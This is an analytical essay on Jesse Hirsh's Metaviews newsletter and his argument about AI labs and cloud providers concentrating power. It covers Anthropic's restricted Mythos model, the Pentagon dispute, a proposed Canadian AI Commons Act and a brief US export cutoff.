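# Jesse Hirsh on the concentration of power in Big Tech and AI companies

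## Jesse Hirsh, the Metaviews newsletter and its subject, authority

Jesse Hirsh is a Canadian technology commentator, public speaker and consultant who writes the newsletter *Metaviews: Future of Authority*. In it he repeatedly argues that artificial intelligence adds to the economic and political power of a few firms. In his view, this harms democracy and countries such as Canada that depend on those firms for software, data storage and computing. Hirsh makes the case across many short issues about current news, so readers have to piece together its premises themselves.

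Hirsh came to the subject through broadcasting. By 2014 he had a weekly, nationally syndicated technology column on radio for the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, according to Ontario Planners' *Jesse Hirsh* (2014). In November 2018 he discussed Facebook's ethical missteps in his regular slot on the CBC show *Metro Morning*, as the media-literacy association AML noted. He studied in the McLuhan Program at the University of Toronto and later took a master's degree on algorithms and predictive analytics, according to *Jesse Hirsh*, a speaker profile from CPA Canada, the accountants' professional body. The program is named after Marshall McLuhan, a media theorist who treated media as environments that shape people whatever their content. Metaviews is still based on the assumption that "environments teach", which probably explains why Hirsh tends to ask who sets the terms on which people use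 a service more than whether a given post is true.

Hirsh's research and consulting company, Metaviews Media Management, describes itself as an open-source intelligence agency, meaning it works from public material. It also produces a podcast, *Metaviews to the Future*, in which Hirsh talks with guests about politics, technology and culture. Episode 73 came out in February 2026. Hirsh has taught on contract in the public policy master's program at McMaster University. The speakers' bureau NSB credits him with "a major research project focusing on the future of authority", whose premise is that constant change makes legitimate authority harder to establish.

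### From a daily to *Future of Authority*

Hirsh published a daily newsletter from 2019 to 2022, and the *Eco Punks Gazette* grew out of it. By autumn 2024, the *Gazette* had slipped from weekly to roughly monthly. Hirsh decided to leave its schedule alone and restart Metaviews on Substack, a newsletter service, this time "with the lens of authority", as he told readers in the *Gazette*'s *Issue 45* on 27 October 2024. Metaviews (2026) lists the welcome post for the new series under 25 October.

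Between 19 March and 7 July 2025, the newsletter went from issue 135 to issue 214, about five issues a week. Over the next nine and a half months it slowed to about two a week, adding 88 issues and passing 300 in mid-April 2026. The subjects vary widely. In June and early July 2025 alone, Hirsh wrote about copyright, echo chambers, ranked ballots in New York, the weather and inequality. The newest issue listed under Hirsh's "Hacking" tag is number 302, "Howl at AI", from 23 April 2026, and none of the issues discussed below is later. They therefore cannot show how Hirsh responded to events that summer and autumn, but those events can still be used to test the argument as it stood in spring.

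*Authority* is the accepted standing to make decisions that others follow. Drivers stop when a police officer raises a hand because they accept that the officer may direct traffic. A robber with a gun can also stop a car, but only by force. In *Future of Authority*, the outline of a talk, Jesse Hirsh calls authority "a design problem." He says people produce legitimacy through platforms, stories and institutions, and others can contest or hack it. In Metaviews' *263*, a guide for readers, he writes, "Authority that can't be questioned isn't authority worth defending."

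Hirsh tends not to distinguish power from authority, though a good deal of his argument depends on which one he means. A company has power without authority when it makes decisions that millions have to live with but hardly anyone accepts its right to make them. Metaviews' *298*, the issue of 9 April 2026, describes the newsletter's focus as authority "and by consequence control". Growing revenue or customers' inability to leave is evidence of a company's power, but showing its authority would require evidence that people defer to it.

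In Metaviews' *288*, which discusses a network of people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for someone), Hirsh distinguishes operational authority, which means running the infrastructure, from epistemic authority, which means the human judgment of what knowledge matters. He adds participatory authority, which lets collaborators explore and contribute without destabilising the system. He was describing Metaviews' own experiments, but the division fits AI companies reasonably well. A firm that runs the servers has operational authority over a chatbot, but whether users should believe the chatbot and whether they get any say in how it works are separate questions.

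At the restart, corporate power was only one of eight subjects Hirsh planned to cover. *Contemplating the Future of Authority* also lists whether machines can hold authority, what becomes of expertise, who watches the watchers, and whether direct digital voting might replace representatives. It describes corporations as under growing scrutiny from employees, customers and communities, a milder view than he had expressed a few years before.

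### The argument before the AI boom

Hirsh made much the same case about social media in *Facebook as Shadow Government*. The issue is undated, but he wrote it when the pandemic had moved council meetings online, so it comes from the years of the daily newsletter and almost certainly from before ChatGPT set off the AI boom at the end of 2022. It is about a *platform*, an online service that others must go through to reach users or customers. His example was his community's Facebook group. Local governments announced policy changes on Facebook, and residents argued in the group, which one volunteer ran. When a resident asked why people were flying Confederate flags in the area, Hirsh replied and others joined in. The whole thread then disappeared without notice or any way to appeal.

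Hirsh wrote that residents were free to leave the Facebook group, and some had started rival groups, but everybody else was already in the main one. Facebook earned more advertising money the longer they stayed, and it gave them no ready tools for governing the group democratically. So he estimated that the unelected forum had more influence on local policy and services than the town council did. He concluded more generally that political and social power had moved from public institutions to private platforms that were "de-facto monopolies".

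He argued more broadly in the same issue that Facebook and Google's parent, Alphabet, had conquered the media industries as a duopoly by automating first the advertising and then much of the production and distribution. This is a clear example of *concentration of power*, in which a small number of firms or people make a growing share of economic or political decisions. A local newspaper that needs readers and advertisers has to follow the two companies' rules.

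Hirsh's argument is weakest where he generalizes from one Facebook group to "many other regions." He gives no count of such groups and no example of a council changing its mind because of one. Facebook built the tools and took the money, but a neighbour deleted the thread, and thousands of neighbours making petty decisions looks more like scattered power than concentrated power. His point about leaving is stronger. People stay on a service they dislike because everyone else is on it, so the owner can keep them without winning their approval. Hirsh thought Facebook was blinded by self-interest rather than overtly malicious, and he proposed a modest remedy. The town could run the forum itself, preferably on its own facilities with open-source tools (software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse).

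His interest in the subject goes back further still. In *The United States of Uber*, Hirsh (2016) quoted a US court ruling in a price-fixing case over Uber. The defendant had argued that a conspiracy among hundreds of thousands of independent drivers was physically impossible. Judge Rakoff answered that a smartphone app could arrange one, and that antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies, need not fall behind technology. Hirsh paired the ruling with a study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who found that Uber's system gave the company information and control that its drivers lacked. Most of the piece is quotation, so it shows more of what Hirsh was reading than of what he concluded.

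In the *Gazette* issue that announced the restart, Hirsh described a "Policy Paradox" in which public policy grows harder to pass and less effective, yet more and more people believe that governments and elites are all-powerful. If he is right, people could also be overestimating the power of technology companies.

### The vocabulary of AI companies

An *AI lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is one. *Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run these models. In May 2026 Anthropic made a data-centre deal with the rocket company SpaceX to ease its shortage of compute, according to an Al Jazeera item listed in Metaviews' *Regulatory Frameworks and the Fragmentation of Sovereignty* (2026).

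With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A hospital with a copy on its own servers can keep running the model even if the maker goes out of business. If the hospital can use a model only through the maker's website, the maker can change the price or withdraw the service.

*Hyperscaler* usually means a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that rents out computing to others. In issue 298, Metaviews applies the word to "companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", which are customers of those cloud companies, on the grounds that they will do anything to scale up their technology and revenue.

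Hirsh's use of "hyperscalers" changes who appears to hold power. In the sentence "hyperscalers are gaining control over software", the word would usually mean the owners of data centres, but Hirsh means the designers of models. A lab with the best model in the world may still depend on a cloud company for computing, and that company can earn money from several labs at once even if its own model is mediocre. Readers can therefore infer little about Amazon from evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead, and such evidence may even suggest that Amazon has lost some bargaining power. Google adds to the confusion because it both runs a large cloud business and trains models at Google DeepMind.

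### How to read Metaviews

Hirsh may not have chosen that definition himself. A reader had written that she did not understand the previous day's issue, and Metaviews published number 298 as a second attempt, saying it would "employ an LLM model with rougher edges". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The issue does not show which sentences are the model's and which are Hirsh's. He published the text under his own name, so it is fair to hold him to its argument. But its exact wording is weak evidence of how he would carefully define a term, and its claims deserve more weight where he also makes them elsewhere.

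Metaviews may well use AI in other issues of the newsletter. In issue 288, it described experiments with agents that gather, interpret and debate material and produce "reports, briefings, narratives, speeches", while people take part as editors and investigators. Much of this was still experimental, and it is unclear how much of it reached the newsletter.

Metaviews mixes analysis with art and fiction. Issue 298 contains the phrase "newsletter / art project", and Hirsh's guide for readers calls the series "an art project as much as it is analysis", meant to detect patterns before they become policy or catastrophe. Metaviews' *Intelligence* describes some pieces in the archive as "deliberately provocative". Hirsh also writes in invented voices. He subtitled issue 178, of 14 May 2025, "Remarks from Canada's Future Minister of AI", and issue 199 "Three Dialogues on What Cannot Be Measured".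 Years earlier he wrote a fictional post in which Alberta leaves Canada to join a Facebook federation. The imagined minister's speech shows what Hirsh thinks is worth imagining, but he may or may not hold the minister's views. He also exaggerates for effect in his own voice. He ends the Facebook issue by hailing "Chairman Mark", then admits that he is joking, "but not entirely".

The newsletter can still be a useful source. An early warning can be correct before anyone has the data to support it, and Hirsh invites readers to challenge and correct what he publishes. But a striking sentence in Metaviews is often a hypothesis to check against other evidence.

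Hirsh also has a commercial interest in the subject. Metaviews' *Hire Us* lists intelligence briefings, strategic foresight and AI-powered research tools among its services, and in June 2026 Metaviews (2026) was promoting briefings to help organisations towards "trustworthy adoption" of AI. A consultant who sells such services gains when clients believe that AI is upending how decisions are made. This interest does not push him only towards alarm, since the same clients are paying to adopt the technology, and he had been criticising platforms for years before. Still, it is a reason to look for outside support for his claims about how fast things are changing.

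The weakest evidence of his reasoning is *Pressure Systems*, a running feature on the Metaviews website. Metaviews' *Start Here* describes it as a way of tracking outside sources, separate from the archive of analysis and essays. A typical edition is one unsigned paragraph above a list of other outlets' news. The edition of 7 May 2026 opens by claiming that alliances of states and corporations "are hardwiring algorithmic authority into critical infrastructure and regulatory frameworks". Its evidence is three of the ten items listed below, which are the SpaceX deal, Beijing's blocking of a $2 billion AI deal, and "pre-release AI testing mandates" in the United States. But the item on testing, from the research institute Data & Society, reports only that the Trump administration had announced its intent to test models before release. The opening paragraph calls this intention a mandate, and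 describes a lab's purchase of data-centre capacity as "capacity consolidation". Other items on the list concern the Welsh election and an Inuit-led university in Nunavut. Such a page shows what Metaviews was watching that week, but readers would have to go to the original articles to find out what had happened.

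## The AI labs as a new centre of power

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and kept it from the general public. Hirsh published issue 297 the next day under the subtitle "Project Glasswing and the End of the Old Order". Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model. Issue 298 followed on 9 April. It contains Hirsh's most direct case that AI labs now hold a kind of power that used to belong to states. The argument in Metaviews goes roughly like this:

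1. Mythos makes it much easier to find and exploit software flaws, including some that have sat unnoticed for decades.
2. Anthropic chooses which governments and companies hear about this first and get to use the model.
3. The price will be "ridiculously high", to keep malicious users out, and the chosen insiders will pay it.
4. Such power outside the state is a direct threat to the state, so the attack on Anthropic by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, starts to seem logical.
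5. A "new regime" is forming beside the "ancien regime", the old order in which members of parliament still change parties to shift the balance of power.

Some of these steps conflict. Hirsh expects the price to keep some buyers out, yet he describes the threat to the state as power in the hands of "any paying customer". He also mixes three claims that need different evidence: that a few labs are gaining power over everyone else, that labs are gaining power over states, and that nobody is in control. It is odd to speak of a new regime if nobody is in control.

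### Who got Mythos, and at what price

Outside testing supports Hirsh's starting point, with a qualification. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where models were already improving fast. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at discovering flaws in practice, because Glasswing's members had reported many more of them but spending on the search had also surged.

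Hirsh credits Mythos mostly with discovering flaws, where the evidence is weaker. Anthropic reports that the model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws. That is impressive, but it does not show how many an older model would have found on the same budget.

Hirsh's claims about access are better supported. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew up the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and that the first members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It calls the arrangement a departure from how companies had released such models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes access as limited to "a few major technology companies", which slightly understates its breadth. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or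 maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Early access was valuable to members. Quartz (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was a partner, so the bank could look for holes in its systems before attackers had a comparable tool. A small credit union outside the programme had to wait, or hope that the makers of its software were members. Hirsh calls Glasswing a "council", which suggests a body that deliberates, but Anthropic describes a programme in which members scan and secure software and Anthropic shares what it learns. Hirsh also tells readers to assume that other, undisclosed councils exist, but gives no evidence of any. Anthropic's control over access was also imperfect. Quartz reported that a small group of users got into Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, without permission,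 on the day of the announcement.

The part of Hirsh's argument about price has held up worst. He wrote that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the price, but VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* reports that the company published it at launch. Members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). That was five times what Anthropic was charging in June for Opus 4.8, its next most advanced model. The difference would matter to a student but probably not to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, so the price alone could never have kept dangerous users out.

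On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), and had safety filters that Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first. Any paying customer could now use most of what insiders had been using. Fable 5.1 had the same base price in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), while Mythos 5.1 remained restricted to vetted partners.

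By November the restricted model had also become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 and $40, less than a third of the preview's price, but only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can buy it. Hirsh was therefore wrong about the mechanism, though the actual one arguably helps his case. Anthropic decides who counts as a legitimate defender, much as a licensing office would, and a rich outsider cannot get in by paying more. Security teams apply to Anthropic for access, which may be a small sign of its authority as well as its power, although some surely apply because they have no better option.

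### Labs and states

Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic began before Mythos. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight. The following January, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to the timeline in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*. In late February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on a Friday.

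According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the Pentagon backed the deadline with two threats. It might use a Korean War-era law to force Anthropic to comply, or label the company a "supply chain risk", a classification usually reserved for firms tied to hostile foreign powers. Platformer called the combination incoherent, and it is hard to see how the state could need a product enough to seize it while considering it too dangerous to use. On 27 February Hegseth chose the label. He demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" in a post that McBeth (2026) quotes in *Anthropic & the Fight to Avoid AI Abuse*.

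Mythos does not explain the attack, because Anthropic announced it almost six weeks later. Hegseth objected that Anthropic would not sell the Pentagon everything it wanted, not that Anthropic sold to anyone who could pay. Hirsh says only that Mythos makes the attack seem logical in hindsight, which is a weaker and more defensible claim. Peter Wildeford came to a similar view before Mythos appeared, writing in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the Pentagon had "a legitimate principle, and a terrible strategy for enforcing it".

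Anthropic had some power over the government because the government depended on Claude. Wildeford noted that Claude was the only frontier AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and President Trump's order allowed the government six months to stop using it. But *AI #158* recounts that OpenAI signed a contract with the department on the same evening that Hegseth designated Anthropic. A state that can choose among several labs can punish one of them, so each good competitor reduces a lab's power over the state.

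Mythos seems to have improved Anthropic's position. Later in the spring, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought in *AI #165* that the company and the White House were on track to get along again, partly because of the model. This is evidence that Anthropic has bargaining power, but it counts against Hirsh's suggestion that a state will attack any power it does not own.

The dispute went to court. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic over one designation, which it treated as retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court left a parallel designation in force. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is close to Hirsh's reasoning, since a seller who can alter a product after delivery keeps some power over the buyer. Still, Anthropic sought relief from judges as any other contractor might, and they were deciding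 the matter under existing law, so established institutions could still constrain AI companies.

Hirsh has a better argument about spying. Intelligence agencies have long relied on zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Hirsh asks how agencies will spy once AI models make those methods "accessible and defensible". If Mythos helps a company fix a flaw that an agency was using, a private firm has taken a capability away from a state without its consent. But agencies could also buy such models to find new flaws, so the net effect is unclear.

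Metaviews has described labs and states both as rivals and as allies. Its digest of 7 May, four weeks after issue 298, referred to "state-corporate alliances". Both descriptions can be accurate in the same month for different firms, as they were for OpenAI and Anthropic in February. But an alliance calls for a different remedy, because a government that shares in the power has little reason to limit it.

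### What nobody controls

Hirsh writes that the tools are changing so fast that "the concept of control is arguably irrelevant", and that the wealthy are deploying systems they do not understand. He was still thinking about the subject two weeks later, when he subtitled issue 302 "The Acceleration of Complexity". Some of the people running the labs agree with him about the speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in which the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, warn that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

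Lab leaders have an interest in that view because it gives them an excuse for not stopping. If it is right, though, it removes most of the contradiction in issue 298, because a handful of companies can have a great deal of power over their customers and very little over the race they are in. Anthropic, for example, controls who may use Mythos, but it does not control whether OpenAI builds something similar, and it may not feel able to pause while OpenAI is doing so.

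### How quickly rivals caught up

Hirsh also argues, in conflict with the rest of the issue, that "the means of production have never been more accessible, or vulnerable", and that whatever power is claimed for Mythos will be claimed for ChatGPT "in a couple of weeks" and by Chinese companies "in a month or two". If that were so, Anthropic's choice of insiders would hardly matter by summer.

This was only slightly early as a forecast of what OpenAI would announce. By 12 May, *The Conversation* was discussing OpenAI's security platform, Daybreak, alongside Mythos, in an article listed in Metaviews' *Mythos AI, Palantir NHS, and Nuclear Gambles* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that "Anthropic is not alone," pointing to similar announcements from other leading companies.

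Comparable results took longer than the couple of weeks Hirsh gave. By June, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe, though Epoch AI still rated Mythos well ahead at exploiting flaws. If Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, models improving at the usual rate would have reached its level only around November.

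Anthropic did not expect to stay ahead for long either, and warned when it announced Glasswing that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. Hirsh was probably too optimistic about how soon this would happen, but a monopoly of a few months is still short.

The use of AI is spreading, but control over access to it is concentrated. Two people with a subscription can now write and check software that once needed a large team. However, a few labs decide who gets the unrestricted versions, and they can raise the price or close an account. The labs in turn rent much of their computing from still larger companies. The phrase "means of production" therefore overstates what a service like Fable 5 gives its customers, who are closer to tenants than owners. People who download an open-weight model do own something, but Anthropic does not offer Mythos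 that way.

A lead of a few months matters more for some tasks than for others. A firm writing payroll software loses little by using last spring's model. But a hospital that gets the best model in April can fix security flaws in its systems before attackers get something similar later in the year, while a hospital without it may still be exposed when they do. Hirsh's worry about insiders is strongest for abilities like these, where most of the advantage comes from being first.

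Competition also weakens Hirsh's evidence from revenue. He cites Anthropic's rapid growth as a sign that the AI boom may not be a bubble. The business newsletter Stratechery, commenting on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, called the core business very profitable but said competition might eliminate all of the profits. If it does, customers will get much of the value, and the labs will have less economic power than their sales suggest.

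### New labs or old platforms

People have long disagreed about whether AI creates new powers or strengthens old ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Large models need enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Google, Microsoft and their peers already controlled, along with the talent and the routes to paying customers. The institute found that the main players had hardly changed between 2023, when new challengers seemed ready to upset the market, and 2025. It also found that the newcomers still among them had powerful backers, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic.

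In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, published by Battelle Media in July 2026, the technology writer John Battelle called OpenAI and Anthropic together "the single greatest threat to the tech industry's hegemony". He was responding to manifestos in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned against trusting the frontier labs with so much power. Battelle read the manifestos as worry about losing customers. In his view, a few companies have owned the relationship with the user for twenty years, and two relative newcomers might now do the same thing better.

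In issue 298, Hirsh is much closer to Battelle. He treats the labs as the new force and hardly mentions the companies behind them. Both men also hope that the technology could escape its owners' control. Battelle imagines AI as a public good, spread as widely as the personal computer and the early open web, and Hirsh thinks people could turn models built for "controlling and containing populations" towards "resistance and freedom". But Battelle expects the labs to repeat Big Tech's methods, so their victory would bring new owners and much the same system, whereas Hirsh's phrase "new regime" implies a bigger change.

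Hirsh's view was closer to AI Now's a year earlier. In Metaviews' *100*, from early 2025, he wrote that companies had promoted AI as a force for democratisation while "its real impact has been to consolidate power in fewer hands". Like AI Now, he insisted that none of this was inevitable.

Glasswing supports Battelle's point in that a young company had a tool that Apple, Google and Microsoft wanted. It also supports AI Now's, because the company then gave those three first use of the tool and sold access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The labs may well be taking customers from the old platforms while paying them more and more. In 2025 AI Now saw no profitable uses of AI, either current or "on the horizon", which is hard to reconcile with Stratechery's reading of Anthropic's accounts. But its argument about who controls the inputs does not depend on that, and AI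 Now says the argument holds whether or not the technology works well, whereas Hirsh's argument in issue 298 requires it to work very well.

### Democratic legitimacy

Hirsh thinks that political systems which "attempt to assert authority and monopolize violence" are in "a growing crisis of legitimacy". He does not explain in issue 298 how Mythos adds to this crisis. He lists it alongside the wealthy's poorly understood systems and climate catastrophe, as if they all had one cause. He offers no polling or other evidence that people accept their governments less because of AI. He comes closest to describing a mechanism in issue 100, where he argues that opaque AI decisions shift accountability from institutions to "unseen algorithms".

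Voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers for leaving a hospital off a list, as they could remove a government that left hospitals open to attack. Shareholders may not be able to either. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, speaking to the Harvard Kennedy School, pointed out that large technology companies used a structure that reserved more than half of the votes for their founders. In her article *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, she argues that a small group of very rich men have steered technology to suit their personal beliefs. Her account concerns the biggest platform companies and does not necessarily fit a lab like Anthropic, but it shows how private power can escape even the usual control by a company's owners.

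Hirsh was writing about wealth and sham participation well before Mythos. Issue 158, from April 2025, was titled "The Tyranny of the Selfishly Wealthy". That June, issue 205 was subtitled "The Pretense of Participation" and issue 206 "How Inequality Became the Infrastructure of Authority". A thought experiment from an interview with Rose Hadshar on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, shows what a pretence of participation could look like at its worst. Elections continue, but biased AI systems run by Big Tech companies help parties choose the candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. Nothing in the Mythos story comes close to this.

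The Pentagon dispute is a harder case for Hirsh because democratic arguments support both sides. Hegseth answered to an elected president and asked only for lawful uses. Amodei was not accountable to voters, but he was refusing to help with the mass surveillance of citizens, which could do democracy a lot of harm. People who dislike private power in principle may prefer it here. Hirsh's sympathy for the state's logic in issue 298 is hard to reconcile with his hopes for resistance and freedom, and he does not say which should take priority.

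There is also a reasonable case for secrecy with Glasswing. Publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws, or releasing the model to everyone in April, would have helped attackers at least as much as defenders. Hirsh's ideal, in issue 100, is authority that is "participatory, distributed, and responsive", and giving everyone the most dangerous tools is a poor way to achieve it. But somebody had to decide who got access first, and that decision could have been public even if the flaws stayed secret. A government agency answerable to a legislature could have set the criteria and heard appeals from those left out, without giving anyone else access to the model.

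## Cloud and computing providers, and Canadian sovereignty

Eleven months before Mythos, Hirsh drafted a law that would create a public agency with power over AI companies. On 13 May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's minister of AI. The next day Metaviews published issue 178, which contains a fictional speech by the AI minister Canada might have had in a parallel timeline, followed by the text of an "AI Commons Act". Hirsh introduces the speech as a glimpse of life "if we were not living in this darkest of timelines", which suggests that he approves of the proposals, though perhaps not of every clause.

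The minister calls AI "a terrain of power" and complains that Canada has left it to the private sector. The companies are competent, the minister concedes, but only "at serving themselves", and new managers would not help because the fault lies in the companies' incentives. Regulating them is therefore not enough, and the minister promises that Canada will also "outbuild them". The bill would do the following:

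- AI systems, data repositories and national compute that serve public purposes become public infrastructure, under state or cooperative ownership.
- A new Crown agency (a body that the government owns but does not run from day to day) operates them. It offers AI services to municipalities, First Nations, cooperatives, civil society groups and small businesses.
- Citizens' assemblies on AI meet every year, and their decisions bind the agency.
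- Ottawa pays for community-run AI labs that work on local needs, such as farming or preserving a language.
- Every private AI system in Canada needs a licence from the agency, which checks it against standards for human rights, labour, the environment and transparency.
- AI surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition become illegal.
- A progressive tax on profits from AI-driven automation pays for social programs, retraining and more public AI.
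- Federal departments adopt AI that helps public servants without replacing them, and design it together with unions and users.
- Canada leads a "Global AI Commons" that shares infrastructure and open-source work, and it offers residency and legal protection to AI whistleblowers.
- A panel that includes unions, technical experts and Indigenous governance bodies reviews the law every five years.

Hirsh's bill has no budget. It would move a lot of power from private companies to one public agency, which would license the companies it competes with. If hospitals preferred a private diagnostic tool to the agency's own, the agency could refuse the private tool a licence. The citizens' assemblies could overrule that decision, but they meet only once a year, so they are a weak check on the agency's daily decisions.

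### Whose sovereignty

Hirsh does not define sovereignty in issue 178. When the minister says that Canada will stop being "a passive user of foreign-owned AI systems", sovereignty seems to belong to the country. But the bill gives citizens' assemblies the final say and puts the local labs under community control. Hirsh probably means that the state owns the machines and the public decides what they are for.

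In this plan, First Nations are customers of the agency, possible users of the local labs and members of the review panel, but the bill gives them no jurisdiction over their own data. A nation that wanted to keep recordings of its elders out of a national data commons could appeal to the agency's duty to respect consent, but it could not veto their inclusion.

Hirsh has returned to the subject often. "Hacker democracy" appears in the titles or subtitles of issue 135, from March 2025, and issue 155, from April, which pairs it with "Indigenous Resurgence". Issue 214, from July, is titled "Sovereignty Is a Simulation" and has a subtitle about "the myths modern states still tell themselves", so Hirsh is probably not a simple nationalist. Issue 246 opens with Hirsh describing the belief that "we still have time" as the most dangerous illusion in Canadian politics, according to the text reproduced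 on Reletter's *Metaviews*. The subtitle of issue 270, from January 2026, is "Avoiding Another Avro Arrow". The Arrow was a Canadian fighter jet that Ottawa cancelled in 1959, and many Canadians still regard it as the country's great lost chance to build its own advanced technology.

Metaviews' unsigned digests express more distrust of the state than the minister's speech does. *Digital Borders, Critical Chokepoints, and the Fog of War* (2026) accuses "state actors in Canada and the US" of presenting digital surveillance as border security. If that is right, a government that also owned the country's AI systems and data repositories would have more data to search. The bill's ban on AI surveillance would help only while Parliament kept it. *Algorithmic Fracture and Care Sovereignty* (2026), published three days before *Digital Borders*, describes decentralised networks as "the only viable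 survival mechanisms", which is hard to reconcile with a Crown agency.

### How dependence works

Issue 178 does not mention Amazon, Microsoft, Google or any other cloud company. The minister attacks the private sector in general, and Hirsh later used "hyperscalers" to mean AI labs. The case against cloud providers has to come mostly from other writers, although it fits Hirsh's argument well.

If a town uses a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits, the chatbot probably runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Chips are the least worrying layer from day to day, because a buyer can keep using them even if Nvidia stops selling to Canada. The trouble would come later, when the owner needed more chips or newer ones. Even products that vendors sell as sovereign depend on this supply. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere to develop AI models to run on Nvidia's chips*, reported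 that Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, would build systems for Nvidia hardware under the customer's direct control.

The owner of the data centre that houses the chips can raise the rent or end the lease. The next layer is the cloud software, which stores files, checks passwords and allocates computing time. A town that has built its services around one company's cloud may need months to move them. According to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*, most Canadian businesses and startups rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, and Canada has the least publicly available compute in the G7. The top layer is the model, which its maker can withdraw overnight if the town reaches it over the internet.

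Each of these owners also answers to a government. Even excellent contracts with all of them do not protect the town from an order that a supplier must legally obey.

Leading AI labs also depend on other companies for computing. Anthropic's data-centre deal with SpaceX in May 2026 made it the customer of a rival, because SpaceX also owns xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX depended on Anthropic too, because the deal gave it a "marquee customer" ahead of its stock-market listing, according to the Al Jazeera summary that Metaviews listed. A customer that rents compute can still bargain if it is large and has several possible suppliers. A small customer, such as a Canadian town, has much less to offer a supplier and usually accepts the terms it is given.

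### Eighteen days without Fable 5

People who worry about dependence on American technology often imagine Washington switching it off. In June 2026 it did, briefly, for two models.

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reported that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic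 called the order disproportionate.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began getting Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the model's withdrawal. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

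Foreign customers lost the models with no public explanation, so the fear of a cut-off was reasonable. Moving to another American lab might not have helped. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

The damage was probably small, however, because hardly anyone could have built an important service on Fable 5 in three days, and the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. A hospital in Halifax that used an older model may not have noticed. The same order would have been far more serious against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year. The order also tested only Canadians' reliance on AI models, because Washington did not touch their cloud storage or data centres.

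The episode fits Hirsh's worry about dependence better than it fits the minister's diagnosis, which blames companies for putting profit before the public. Anthropic had a financial interest in continuing to serve Canadians, but the American government stopped it. A Canadian law that taxed and licensed Anthropic would have made no difference, although a Canadian alternative might have.

Storing everything in Canada would not have helped either, because the order depended on people's nationality. Under it, an American in Toronto could have kept access while a Canadian engineer in California could not, but Anthropic was unable to tell them apart. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

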